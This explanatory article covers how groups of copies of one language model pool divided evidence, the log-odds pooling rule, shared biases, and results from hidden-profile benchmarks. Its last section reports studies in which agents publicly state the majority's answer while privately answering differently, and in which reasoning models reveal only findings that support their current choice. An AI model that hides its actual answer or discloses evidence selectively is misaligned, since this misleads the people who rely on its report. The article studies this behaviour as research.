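# Groups made of copies of one language model: how well they pool separate evidence, and why they make the same mistakes

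## What is a group of copies, and what would perfect pooling achieve?

A language model is a neural network that continues text one fragment at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights are stored as a file, so an operator can load them onto as many machines as the budget allows and run many instances of the same model at once. Each running instance is a *copy*. It has the same weights as the other copies, but its own prompt, context (the text it is processing) and random sampling. Many AI systems use copies. Some ask a dozen copies the same question and take the majority answer. Others split documents among copies that then discuss what they found, or have one copy check another's work.

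One question about such groups is whether they reach the answer that all the evidence supports when each copy holds a different part of it. Another is why models with the same or similar training tend to get the same items wrong, and how this affects majority votes and models that check other models. A group can fail because its members never share their evidence, or because they share all of it and then misread it in the same way. Both failures look the same from outside, because the group ends up with a confident wrong answer, but fixing one does little to fix the other. Some arithmetic separates them and also lets us compare real groups with the answer that a group free of both failures would reach.

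### What copies share and where they differ

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text. This produces a *base model*, which can continue almost any document but does not reliably follow instructions. They then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, which uses example answers, human ratings and tasks with checkable results. Developers can build several products from one base model. A *uniform group* consists of copies of one model, and a *mixed group* consists of different models, though two of these may share a base model or have learned from much the same text.

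Copies share everything stored in the model's weights, including the facts it learned, the gaps in its knowledge, and its habits of reading. These habits include how much it trusts a company's press release compared with a court filing, and whether it finds a claim more believable when the tone is confident. A committee of people usually includes someone more sceptical than the rest, but a uniform group of copies doesn't unless a prompt makes one of them more sceptical.

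Three things can still vary between copies. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text and the software draws one at random, so identical prompts can lead to different texts and sometimes different answers. The prompts can also differ, for example when one copy has instructions to argue the opposite case. Finally, copies can have different evidence. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually clear example of this in InfoDelphi, a forecasting system that answers yes/no questions from prediction markets. All its agents run one model with one prompt. Every agent receives the half of the retrieved documents that best matches the question, and the software deals out the other half in turn, so each agent has some documents that no other agent has seen. The common half is *shared evidence* and the rest is *private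 evidence*.

### Polling and pooling

*Polling* means asking several members the same question on the same evidence and combining their answers, usually by majority vote. In a uniform group with identical prompts, any disagreement comes from random sampling, and the vote averages that out. As the number of copies grows, the majority settles on whichever answer the model gives most often. If the model reaches the right answer in 40% of its runs and one particular wrong answer in the other 60%, a thousand copies will return the wrong one almost every time. (With correlated errors the votes also carry less information than their number suggests, a loss that researchers express as an *effective number of votes*, the number of independent voters who would be as informative.)

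*Pooling* means combining different pieces of evidence, held by different members, into one judgment. Their answers may differ because they have seen different evidence, and the group should use that difference rather than average it away.

The two tasks call for different formulas. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, a survey of ways to merge several people's probabilities, Dietrich and List (2014) give the example of a panel of climate experts who all put the probability of some event at 0.9. If the experts have the same information and read it the same way, the panel should also say 0.9. But if each expert started from a much lower probability and moved up to 0.9 on separate private evidence, the panel has several independent reasons to move up and should end above 0.9. A weighted average can't go above 0.9 here, because it always stays within the range of the numbers being averaged. Dietrich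 and List therefore recommend a geometric average when everyone has the same information, and multiplication when the information is private.

How far a group should move its belief depends on where its members started. *Bayesian Group Belief* (Dietrich, 2008) tabulates cases for two people who each arrive at 75% on separate evidence. If both began at 50%, the group belief is 90%. If both began at 75%, their evidence was uninformative and the group stays at 75%. If both began at 90%, each has found evidence against the hypothesis, and the group belief falls to 50%. The members report the same number in all three cases, so a procedure that uses only the final reports cannot be right in all of them.

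### The correct pool in log-odds

The general rule is easy to see in log-odds. The odds of an answer are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0. Log-odds of +1 and +2 correspond to 73% and 88%, and −1 and −2 to 27% and 12%. On this scale, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, becomes addition. Each item of evidence has a weight, which is the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the item is if the answer is true than if it is false. Taking the item into account means adding its weight to the log-odds.

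Now let N members start from the same *prior* (the probabilities they hold before any evidence comes in) and read the same shared evidence, which brings each of them to log-odds s. Member i also holds private evidence of weight wᵢ and so reports s + wᵢ. Someone who had seen everything would count the shared evidence once and each private item once:

s + (w₁ + w₂ + … + wɴ)

The sum of the members' reports is instead N × s plus all the private weights. It contains the shared evidence N times, which is N − 1 times too many. Take the surplus away and the correct pool remains:

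**pooled log-odds = sum of the members' log-odds − (N − 1) × s**

Dietrich derives the same rule as a product, for any number of competing hypotheses. For each hypothesis, the group multiplies the members' probabilities and divides by the common starting probability raised to the power N − 1, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The formula doesn't use the content of the private evidence, so members need not describe what they saw, which matters when it is too long or too confidential to pass on.

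The derivation assumes the common prior and *conditionally independent* private items, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, learning one item does not change the probability of another. Plain independence would be the wrong assumption, because two jurors who separately notice signs of guilt hold correlated evidence, since guilt makes both observations more likely. Dietrich explains that this correlation comes from whether the defendant is guilty, so it disappears once one supposes the defendant guilty (or innocent).

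Suppose four copies judge whether a company will miss a debt payment. All four read the public accounts, which point to no, with log-odds of −2. Each copy also reads one internal document that the other copies don't have, and each document adds 1 to the log-odds of yes.

| Method | Log-odds of yes | Probability of yes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared evidence alone | −2 | 12% |
| Each copy alone | −1 | 27% |
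| Average of the four reports | −1 | 27% |
| Sum of the four reports, uncorrected | −4 | 2% |
| Correct pool: −4 − 3 × (−2) | +2 | 88% |

A majority vote is four to nil for no, although the evidence as a whole favours yes by about seven to one. Psychologists call a task like this a *hidden profile*, and experimenters now give such tasks to language models. The average counts the shared evidence correctly but gives each private document only a quarter of its weight. The uncorrected sum gives the private documents their full weight but counts the shared evidence four times, which outweighs them and makes the result worse than no aggregation at all.

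The correction is easier to apply with copies than with people. With people, someone has to find out what each member believed before the private evidence arrived, and if those beliefs differ, the group must first agree on a compromise. With copies, the operator can run one more copy on the shared evidence alone and read off s, provided the model's stated probabilities mean what they should.

Partial overlap is harder to handle. If two of the four copies retrieve the same internal document, the group has only three separate documents, and the right total is −2 + 3 = +1, or 73%, but the formula still gives +2. Dietrich shows that evidence held by some members but not all makes their private information positively correlated, which breaks the independence assumption. The group can avoid this by first giving such evidence to every member, so that it becomes part of the shared evidence. Otherwise,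 each subgroup that has evidence in common must submit its own probability, and in the worst case the number of subgroups roughly doubles with each added member. Copies that search the web with the same habits will presumably often find the same pages.

Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, apply the product rule to language models. They estimate each agent's probabilities over the options of a multiple-choice question from repeated answers, then multiply the agents' probabilities together. By default they assume a uniform prior, which amounts to setting s to zero and so removes the correction. They note that the product is exact only under conditional independence and grows overconfident as the agents' knowledge overlaps. Uniform groups are the extreme case of overlap. Zhang and colleagues count an agent's training data as part of its private information,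 but copies have identical training data, so it gives them no private information. Four copies that had read only the public accounts in the example would get −8, or 0.03%, by multiplying, when the right answer is still −2. The overconfidence caused no sharp loss of accuracy in their tests, but multiple-choice accuracy depends only on the top option, which is no at both −8 and −2. When private evidence points the other way, leaving out the correction can reverse the answer, as in the table.

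Zhang and colleagues also prove that no vote or debate can be more informative than the members' private evidence taken together. A vote's result depends only on what the members saw, so somebody with all the evidence could work out the result and ignore it whenever that was better.

This suggests an obvious alternative to pooling by formula, which is to put all the evidence in front of one copy. In a group of people, moving the documents to one desk leaves the other members' judgment behind. Copies have no separate judgment to leave behind. So one copy with everything in its context is the natural comparison for any uniform group, and a group earns its place mainly where that is impractical: the evidence is too long for one context, say, or confidentiality keeps it in separate places, or there is no time to read it in sequence. (The theorem concerns the information available. It does not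 guarantee that a model reading a very long context uses all of it well.)

### A misreading common to every copy

So far we have assumed that every member reads its own evidence correctly. Dietrich's derivation includes an axiom that the group accepts each member's own assessment of how strongly its evidence bears on the question. A group of people has little choice about this, since only that member has seen the evidence. But any error in the assessment carries over into the pooled result.

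Suppose that each private item really has a weight of +0.2 towards the right answer, and that the model's habits of reading make every copy score such items 0.3 too low. Each copy's score also varies by independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. There is no shared evidence, so the group starts at 0 and the correct pool is just the sum of the scores. Each copy now contributes −0.1 on average instead of +0.2. With N copies the total centres on −0.1 × N, while the noise, which partly cancels, has a standard deviation of √N. The group is right when the total comes out above zero. Assuming normally distributed noise, the chances are:

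| Number of copies | Right, with the common misreading | Right, without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 46% | 58% |
| 16 | 34% | 79% |
| 100 | 16% | 98% |

One copy does only slightly worse than a coin toss, because the noise is much larger than the bias. Sixteen copies have a bias of −1.6 against noise of 4, and a hundred have a bias of −10 against noise of 10. The bias grows with N and the noise only with the square root of N, so adding members makes the group less accurate and more confident. The total for a hundred copies is centred on −10, which would mean odds of about 22,000 to 1 against the right answer, while a correct reading of the same evidence totals +20. This happens even though the pooling is perfect and every item is included in the total.

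The misreading harms the group's accuracy more because all members share it than because it is large. If each of the hundred members instead had an error of the same typical size, but drawn independently and as often too high as too low, the group would be right about 97% of the time, because the errors would mostly average out with the rest of the noise.

The effect of a common misreading also depends on its size relative to the evidence. If every copy read its item only 0.1 too low, each would still add +0.1 on average, and a hundred copies would be right 84% of the time. Adding copies makes the group less accurate only when the common bias outweighs the evidence it distorts, so uniform groups are most at risk when the evidence is weak and ambiguous. A common misreading of the *shared* evidence is also less dangerous than a misreading of private items, as long as the group applies the correction.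 The correct pool counts shared evidence once, so the error stays the same size however many copies join, instead of being multiplied by N as it is in the uncorrected sum.

Li and colleagues reach a similar split by analysing forecasting error. For agents like theirs, which differ only in the documents they hold, the expected squared error of the average forecast equals the squared bias that the agents share, plus the average variance of a single agent, minus a term for how much the agents' forecasts differ from one another. Giving the agents different documents increases this disagreement. In their simplest model, where public and private documents contribute equally to the variance of an agent's error, doing so lowers the correlation between two agents' errors from 1 to 0.5. They acknowledge that agents built on the same model plausibly also make correlated errors on different documents,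 and show that this reduces the gain but doesn't eliminate it.

The squared bias remains. InfoDelphi's forecasts, for example, were still biased towards yes after the agents had traded their documents. Li and colleagues corrected this from outside the group by moving any average above 30% halfway back to 30%, so that a forecast of 70% becomes 50%. They chose those figures using questions whose outcomes they already knew. More deliberation among the copies would probably not have produced them, since every copy was biased in the same direction.

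### Why copies come close to Aumann's conditions

The common prior is the hardest assumption for people to satisfy and the easiest for copies. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976), which made the assumption famous in economics, proves that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for some event are *common knowledge*, then those probabilities are equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. This is a strong condition, but two people who tell each other their probabilities, and trust each other, meet it.

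The proof uses the set of situations that the two people's common knowledge does not rule out. Person 1's information divides this set into groups of situations that person 1 cannot tell apart. If it is common knowledge that person 1's probability for the event is q, then it is q in every group, and so it is q over the whole set. The same reasoning applies to person 2's probability. Both are probabilities of the same event over the same set, computed from the same prior, so they must be equal.

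In Aumann's illustration, two people consider a coin of unknown bias, and both start out thinking every bias equally likely. Each privately sees one toss. The person who saw heads puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the person who saw tails puts it at 1/3. Once they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If each instead sees several tosses without knowing how many the other saw, they can no longer work out the other's evidence from the number alone, because three heads in four tosses also leads to 2/3. They may need to exchange updated numbers over further rounds, but the numbers still end up equal.

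Aumann cites the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that rational people who had always received the same information would have no basis for different probabilities, and so would share a common prior. Dietrich disagrees and thinks that people can differ even with the same information. The dispute is hard to settle for people, because no two have had the same life. Copies of a language model come close to meeting Harsanyi's condition. They received exactly the same information in training, and with the same prompt and evidence they assign the same probabilities to every next fragment of text, apart from small numerical differences between machines. The argument for using copies to pool evidence is that when one reports an unexpected number, another has good reason to attribute the difference to evidence it has not seen, rather than to a different temperament or school of thought.

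This case has two weaknesses. First, a language model may not behave like a Bayesian reasoner at all. Its answer can shift with the wording of the question, and then the copies have no single prior to share. Different role prompts also make the copies less alike. Second, copies can agree and still be wrong. The theorem guarantees that their probabilities will be equal, but not that their common prior leads them to interpret the evidence correctly, so the hundred copies in the table above could satisfy it perfectly and agree on the wrong answer. Aumann suggested that when people respect each other's opinions but still disagree, each may suspect the other of systematic bias in weighing evidence. Copies have the same bias, so it gives them no reason to disagree.

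### Agreement that leaves evidence unused

Even agents that read flawlessly can agree without fully pooling their evidence. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) studies two agents with a common prior and finitely many possible observations, who take turns announcing their probabilities and revising them. They always agree after a finite number of steps, but sometimes on a different probability from the one they would have reached by showing each other their evidence.

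Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) give a short example in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*. Alice and Bob each privately toss a fair coin, and the question is whether the two results differ. Alice's own coin tells her nothing about this, so she says 50%, and Bob says 50% for the same reason. They agree at once and stop, and neither has learned anything from the other's number. If Alice had told Bob how her coin landed, he would have known the answer.

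Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis call such cases rare, and in their model the agents reach the fully pooled answer in one step with probability 1. A small change to the example shows why. Suppose Bob's coin lands heads 51% of the time. Alice now says 49% if her coin shows heads and 51% if it shows tails, so Bob can infer her coin from her number and knows the answer. This works only if Alice gives exact numbers and Bob can decode them. A language model that rounds both figures to "about even" reveals no more than Alice did when the coins were fair. Such cases are rare for ideal reasoners who announce probabilities to unlimited precision, but that is a weak guide to how often they arise for copies that talk in ordinary sentences.

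A stronger guarantee holds when private signals are conditionally independent given the answer and follow the same distribution. *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning* (Mossel, Sly and Tamuz, 2011) proves that, under these conditions, any form of communication that ends in agreement on a probability ends at the fully pooled probability. Kong and Schoenebeck prove a version for near-agreement: if each agent's unshared evidence would add at most ε of information about the answer, the unshared evidence of all n agents together would add at most n × ε. Neither result covers the coin example, because the two tosses are independent at first but become dependent once one knows whether they differ. Agreement can fall short of full pooling when pieces of evidence are informative only in combination, such as an alibi in one document and the time of the crime in another.

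The debt example is of the safe kind. If the copies are ideal reasoners, the first announces 27%. The second knows that the public accounts alone would give 12%, infers that the first has seen a document of weight +1, adds its own document and announces 50%. The third says 73% and the fourth 88%, and on the next round the others move to 88%. If the copies had instead treated each other's numbers as opinions to average, all four would have started at 27%, agreed and stopped there. Exchanging only yes/no verdicts is riskier still. Mossel and colleagues note that common knowledge of which answer each agent prefers is not generally enough for even a very large group to find the truth.

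An observer also cannot tell from the transcript whether pooling has finished. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) proved that almost any finite sequence of announced probabilities could open a rational exchange. The only restriction is that once one party claims complete certainty, the other must agree at once. In one of their examples, the two parties say 1/4 four times in a row, apparently in full agreement, and then both move to 3/4. Each repetition had ruled out possibilities that a listener without their background knowledge could not see.

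## Do copies find the answer when each holds part of the evidence?

Experimenters can't tell from a transcript whether a group has finished pooling its evidence, so they decide in advance which facts each member gets. In a hidden-profile task, they also know which option the combined facts support, so they can compare the group with a single member who has all the facts. If the single member finds the answer and the group doesn't, the group either didn't share all its evidence or didn't combine it correctly.

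### Hidden profiles in human groups

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose a student body president from three invented candidates. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points against four each for B and C. Some groups read the complete profiles. In other groups, each of A's good points and each of B's faults went to only one student, while everyone read about A's faults and B's good points. Each student therefore knew two good points and four faults for A, but four good points and one fault for B. Together, the four students still had the full profiles.

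Groups with complete profiles chose candidate A 83% of the time, according to a textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. Groups with divided profiles tended to choose whichever candidate most members had preferred at the start. Stasser and Titus tested the students' memory and found that discussion had mostly preserved their distorted view of the candidates.

They explain this by biased sampling. People mention only some of what they know, and a fact is more likely to come up if more people know it. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to one member comes up 30% of the time, and a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. In a hidden profile, both tendencies favour the wrong candidate.

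Later work on people fits this account. A meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), which *Consilience* (2026) summarises, found that groups talked much more about common than unique information and were less likely to reach the right answer than groups with full information. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three also talked more about what they all knew, but only the amount of unique information they discussed affected how good their decisions were.

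### HiddenBench

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) gave such tasks to groups of copies. In one task, four agents play the leaders of a village that must evacuate to West City, East Town or North Hill. All four know that West City is across a bridge and has hotels stocked with supplies, and that East Town is beyond a tunnel and offers shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school without privacy, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails there.

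Each agent also holds one private fact: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, or a massive fire has blocked the truck. The first two facts together rule out the bridge and the last two rule out the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill. Without the fact about the dam, a river just below the bridge is, if anything, reassuring. The evidence is informative only in combination, so the agents have to tell each other the facts, because adding up their log-odds would not recover the answer.

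The full benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks of this kind. Li, Naito and Shirado ran it on 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, with ten sessions per task and every member of a group running the same model. On average, 30.1% of a group's members chose the right option after the discussion, whereas single agents with all the facts chose it 80.7% of the time.

These two figures can be used to roughly separate the two ways a group can fail. Groups scored about 70 points below perfect. Single agents given every fact still scored 19 points below perfect, and better exchange would not have fixed those errors. The other 51 points were lost because the facts were divided among the agents.

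On three of the tasks, Li, Naito and Shirado compared groups of GPT-4.1 copies, an OpenAI model from 2025, with 24 groups of four people. The people chatted for 15 minutes and earned a bonus for a correct answer.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human groups | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 groups | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

A single GPT-4.1 agent with all the facts did better than a single person with all the facts, but discussion helped the copies less than it helped the people. The human groups closed about 54% of the gap between their starting point and their score with full information, while the copies closed about 31%. Both percentages are imprecise because there were only three tasks and 24 human groups.

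The first column may explain part of the difference. If 12.5% of people start with the right answer, about 41% of groups of four will contain at least one of them, assuming that members are right or wrong independently. For groups of four copies, the figure is about 3%. Copies read the shared facts in the same way, so they nearly always start with the same answer, and none has to defend it against another copy that disagrees. Stasser and Titus predicted that groups would exchange more information if their members disagreed at the start.

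The agents' unanimity is also weak evidence that East Town is the right choice, since any copy with the shared facts would favour it. But HiddenBench's prompts present the discussion as messages from other people, so the agents have no reason to discount one another's agreement.

Models differed widely in how well their copies pooled evidence. Groups of Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 67.1%, compared with 98.1% for one agent with all the facts. Groups of the smaller Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55.0%. Discussion did not help GPT-5-Nano, whose score fell by 0.4 points. GPT-5 with its reasoning set to the minimum had the largest gap between a group and a fully informed agent, at 75 points. The GPT-5 models did well when one agent had all the facts, but their groups did not clearly beat groups of the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini. A model's skill at solving a task alone is therefore a poor guide to how well its copies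 will pool evidence.

Li, Naito and Shirado also read the transcripts. Agents in the better groups remarked on facts that were new to them and asked for more. In the weaker groups, one agent would propose East Town and the rest would agree before they had shared their private facts.

### What brings the private facts out

Li, Naito and Shirado then varied the discussion, mostly with GPT-4.1 on three tasks. Accuracy rose from 10.8% with five rounds to 23.3% with fifteen, then fell to 13.3% with twenty. They suggest that long discussions reinforce a wrong consensus, but the fall could be chance, given the margins they report on the last two figures (6.9 and 3.3 points).

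Accuracy stayed between 20% and 24% when prompts asked the agents to cooperate or to reason step by step. Telling the agents that their information differed raised it to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything they knew raised it to 46.7%. So the agents failed partly because they didn't know the set-up, but even with explicit instructions they stayed well below the 73.3% of an agent with all the facts.

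Instructing one of the four agents to dissent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%, about as much as telling all of them to share information. This fits the idea that groups of copies do worse because they start out unanimous. However, a second dissenter brought accuracy back down to 34.2%, and with Gemini-2.5-Flash a single dissenter cut accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%. Groups of that model were already finding the answer on these tasks, and an agent told to disagree could argue them out of it. Before adding a dissenter to a group of copies, one would need to know whether the group is converging too early, and its apparent agreement doesn't show that.

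Another experiment tried to distinguish between agents failing to disclose facts and failing to combine them. In one condition, the software attached everything an agent knew to its first message. In another, an extra agent acted as a secretary and summarised the others' disclosures after each round. If the members disclose enough but lose track of it, the secretary should help, and if they don't disclose enough, only the forced disclosure should help. A further test used a lighter structure that didn't force agents to disclose everything. For two rounds, each agent had to give one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong, and then it summarised the evidence and voted. Li, Naito and Shirado ran all of these on 18 tasks.

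| Accuracy on 18 tasks | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| With a secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured exchange | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Forced disclosure | 92.6% | 98.2% |

GPT-4.1 copies nearly always choose correctly once they have every fact. The secretary's summary of what they volunteered helps little because they volunteered too little. Gemini-2.5-Flash groups gained much more from the summary, so their members must have been disclosing useful facts but failing to act on them.

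The scores in the first row of the table are oddly low. On the whole benchmark, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55.0% after ordinary discussion, and the scores that Li, Naito and Shirado give for GPT-4.1 at different group sizes imply an average of about 34%. Three of the 18 tasks were the handmade ones, on which GPT-4.1 had previously scored 23.3%. If it scored the same again, it must have scored about zero on the other fifteen, which were a random sample. A random sample is unlikely to score that low by chance, so something else about these runs probably differed. The high scores under forced disclosure don't depend on the baseline, but the improvements over ordinary discussion may be exaggerated.

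### Where the HiddenBench results may not carry over

GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks. It generated 200 candidates, and the researchers kept a task only if single GPT-4.1 agents solved it at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own share. This ensures that the tasks are real hidden profiles, at least for GPT-4.1, but it also removes every task that GPT-4.1 cannot solve reliably with all the facts. Li, Naito and Shirado conclude from forced disclosure that weak reasoning, memory or aggregation is not the main source of failure. That holds for these tasks, but the filter had already removed the tasks that would reveal such weaknesses.

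The evacuation task also made private facts harder to share than they often are in practice. Each agent received eight unlabeled facts in random order, seven shared and one private, and had to keep its messages to one or two sentences. It had no particular reason to favor the private fact, and if it picked two of the eight at random, it would mention the private one in a quarter of its messages. Real systems often give agents a better idea of what the others lack. For example, an agent that reads one network log while other agents read different logs can work out that none of them has seen its log.

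Li, Naito and Shirado also report that larger groups do worse. After discussion, GPT-4.1 groups of three scored 51%, groups of four 32%, groups of five 18%, groups of six 28% and groups of seven 2%. The last three figures rest on five tasks each, and every group size had its own tasks, so the groups differed in task difficulty as well as size. Some decline would be likely even if agents in large groups shared facts as readily as those in small ones, because the instructions for writing the tasks require that the answer not be identifiable if any one private fact is missing. If each fact has an 80% chance of coming out, all four come out 41% of the time and all seven 21% of the time. A missing fact would matter less if the evidence overlapped or added up gradually.

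### Silo-Bench

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 30 tasks modelled on programming exercises, with the input split evenly among 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 agents that all run the same model. Ten tasks only require collecting information from each agent, such as finding the largest number in a list split among them. Ten depend mainly on communication between neighbouring agents, such as computing a running total, where each agent needs the sum of the pieces before its own. The last ten, which include sorting the whole list and multiplying matrices, may require data from every agent to reach every other agent.

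The agents sent messages to named recipients, broadcast to everyone, or wrote to shared files, depending on the run. They had up to 100 rounds, and each chose what to send. Each agent was told in its prompt that no single agent had enough information to solve the task. The task also lacked the defining feature of a hidden profile, which is shared evidence that points to a wrong answer.

Even so, with DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of three open-weight models, an average of only 36.9% of agents submitted the exact answer. The average was 16.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% for Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. DeepSeek's average fell from 61% in pairs to 40% in groups of ten and 18% in groups of a hundred. It never succeeded on the third kind of task with 50 or more agents. Liu and colleagues ran each configuration once, so small differences mean little, but a decline this large across 30 tasks and three ways of communicating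 is unlikely to be due to chance.

They also gave partial credit for answers that were nearly right.

| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Exact answer | Partial credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collection tasks | 62.0% | 88.0% |
| Neighbour tasks | 35.1% | 59.7% |
| Tasks that mix all the data | 11.7% | 27.9% |

Liu and colleagues interpret the gap between the columns as a failure to combine information that the agents had already gathered. Partial credit alone doesn't show this, because an agent can come close to the right answer without reaching it either by calculating badly or by not having heard from everyone. On collection tasks, answers within a tolerance of the truth earned partial credit, and an agent that correctly averages data from only 95 of 100 agents will be close to the right average. On sorting tasks, partial credit depended on the longest correctly ordered sequence in the answer, and even a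 shuffled list contains some numbers in the right order.

The logs are better evidence. Liu and colleagues classified about 300 runs, roughly half of them successful. In 112 runs, agents submitted answers before they had heard from enough colleagues; one agent in a group of 100 had contacted only 28 others and answered 208 instead of 114. In 90, the agents ended with different answers. In 86, an agent had received all the data it needed and still got the answer wrong, for example 619 instead of 620. A run could show more than one of these faults. Agents often failed to combine the evidence, but they failed to gather it more often, even though the prompt had warned them that their own data was not enough.

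Results on single tasks show the same ambiguity. DeepSeek's groups scored 100% at finding which option had won a vote, 93% at finding the largest number and 6% at computing a checksum (a number that depends on every block of the data). All three tasks can use the same simple plan, in which each agent sends a partial result to one agent, which combines them and reports back. The checksum is harder for a language model to calculate, but a missing block also almost always changes it, whereas a vote usually has the same winner even if two agents never report.

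The agents generally found sensible plans. When they looked for the largest number, they sent nearly all their messages to one agent, which acted as a collector although nobody had given it that role. On the hardest tasks, no run with a collector succeeded, while a third of the runs without one did. Liu and colleagues think the collectors had too much data to process. Group size could also explain the failures, if larger groups are more likely both to produce a collector and to fail.

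Liu and colleagues also gave all the data to one agent, which is the most important comparison for copies. In their results for GPT-OSS-120B, the single agent beat the group at every size and on all three kinds of task. On collection tasks, its score fell from 97% with two agents' worth of data to 20% with a hundred agents' worth, but the group scored only 10% at that larger size. Dividing the data therefore didn't help even when there was too much for one agent to handle reliably. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the group scores in this comparison average 62% for pairs, while Liu and colleagues report 34% for pairs of the same model elsewhere.

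### Disclosure or integration?

Copies that have all the facts choose correctly more than 90% of the time on HiddenBench, but agents on Silo-Bench often submit a wrong answer even when their messages contain all the data. Most of this difference is due to the kind of task.

In a hidden profile, the hard part is realising that a fact is worth mentioning. An agent that knows about the dam doesn't know that another agent is worried about the river, and the shared facts give everyone a satisfactory answer that doesn't involve the dam. Once all four private facts have been shared, reaching the conclusion takes one or two steps of ordinary reasoning. In a Silo-Bench task, every agent knows that the others need its numbers or a summary of them. The agents struggle instead to keep track of who has reported and to calculate without mistakes, and larger groups have more of both to do.

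The filter in HiddenBench left little room for failures of integration, and the prompt in Silo-Bench removed the main obstacle to disclosure, which widened the contrast between their results. The two findings are compatible, and neither shows that copies generally fail at one stage rather than the other. Liu and colleagues' logs suggest that exchange remains the more frequent problem even when the prompt encourages it. Integration becomes the limit when an answer needs exact work on a lot of data. HiddenBench is probably the closer model for copies that judge a company's prospects from a dozen documents, while copies that reconcile a dozen ledgers are in the same position as the agents in Silo-Bench.

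### Withheld dissent and one-sided evidence

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, measured both stages on one task. In August and September 2026, they tested nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each in groups made up only of its own copies. In their main task, five agents choose between two job candidates by counting favourable findings, all of equal weight. A shared briefing contains three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. A typical agent also holds two private findings for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, so it counts four to three for the weaker candidate and makes the wrong choice. The pooled findings favour the stronger candidate, by eleven to eight if all five agents are typical. In some tasks, up to three agents have enough private findings to identify the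 stronger candidate on their own. In each of three rounds, an agent announces a recommendation and may reveal one of its findings.

After each round, the researchers also used a separate query to ask each agent for an answer that nobody else would see. They say an agent is withholding when its last private answer differed from the visible majority's but it publicly gives the majority's answer. They claim only that the private answer is what the model gives when told that nobody else will see it, not that it is what the model really believes.

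Mansuri and colleagues explain the effect of withholding with a simple model. Suppose that almost everyone in a large group has the wrong answer and a few members have the right one. Each of those few faces a majority against it. With probability c it states the majority's answer, and it then adopts that answer privately with probability a. The correct minority therefore loses a fraction c × a of its members per round. With probability 1 − c a member states its own view, and visible dissent makes others reconsider. If γ is the net rate at which reconsidering moves members towards the right answer, the minority gains (1 − c) × γ. It grows when the gain exceeds the loss, which happens when

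**c < γ / (γ + a)**

For example, the limit is about 55% when γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5. A correct minority can eventually win over the group if it withholds less than this, but disappears if it withholds more. If members state the majority's view but never adopt it (a = 0), the limit rises to 100%, because they still privately hold the right answer and can state it later.

The measurements broadly fit the model. The further a group's withholding rate was above its own limit, the less the group gained from discussion. This held on the hiring task, HiddenBench and a medical diagnosis benchmark, but the pattern was unclear on a benchmark of questions that require several documents to answer. Agents withheld less when told to state their honest answer even if everyone else disagreed, and more when told that the team valued agreement.

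Mansuri and colleagues also wrote down their predictions and then controlled withholding directly. When the software replaced every public answer with the visible majority's answer, the gain from discussion nearly vanished. When it published the agents' private answers instead, only GPT-4o-mini, the oldest OpenAI model in the study, gained more. The other three models in this experiment already gave the same answers in public and in private, so hidden disagreement was not limiting their gains.

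Mansuri and colleagues measured how often a group revealed enough findings to settle the question, and how often it then answered correctly. A group's accuracy is roughly the product of the two. Groups of GPT-4o-mini revealed enough findings more often than groups of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, but then answered correctly less often. The reasoning models tended to reveal findings that supported their current choice and withhold those that pointed to the right candidate. This preference for supporting facts is the second half of Stasser and Titus's account, and copies have difficulty avoiding it because the shared briefing leads them all to the same first choice.

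Selective disclosure also changes what "withheld dissent" means for these models. In most of the rounds that Mansuri and colleagues count as withholding by reasoning models, the shared evidence supported the majority, and so did the agent's new private answer. Such an agent may be following the evidence it has seen, which is one-sided because the other agents chose what to reveal, rather than giving in to pressure. The mathematical model doesn't include evidence, and it underestimates how often groups recover from a wrong start. Those recoveries occur when agents share their private findings.

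Reasoning also reduced the gain from discussion. The gain rose in all six models tested with reasoning switched off (or, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the lowest available setting), and the agents were less likely to adopt the majority's answer in private. Reasoning helps a copy that has all the evidence, but in a group it seems to help the copy find good reasons for whichever conclusion the evidence so far happens to favour.

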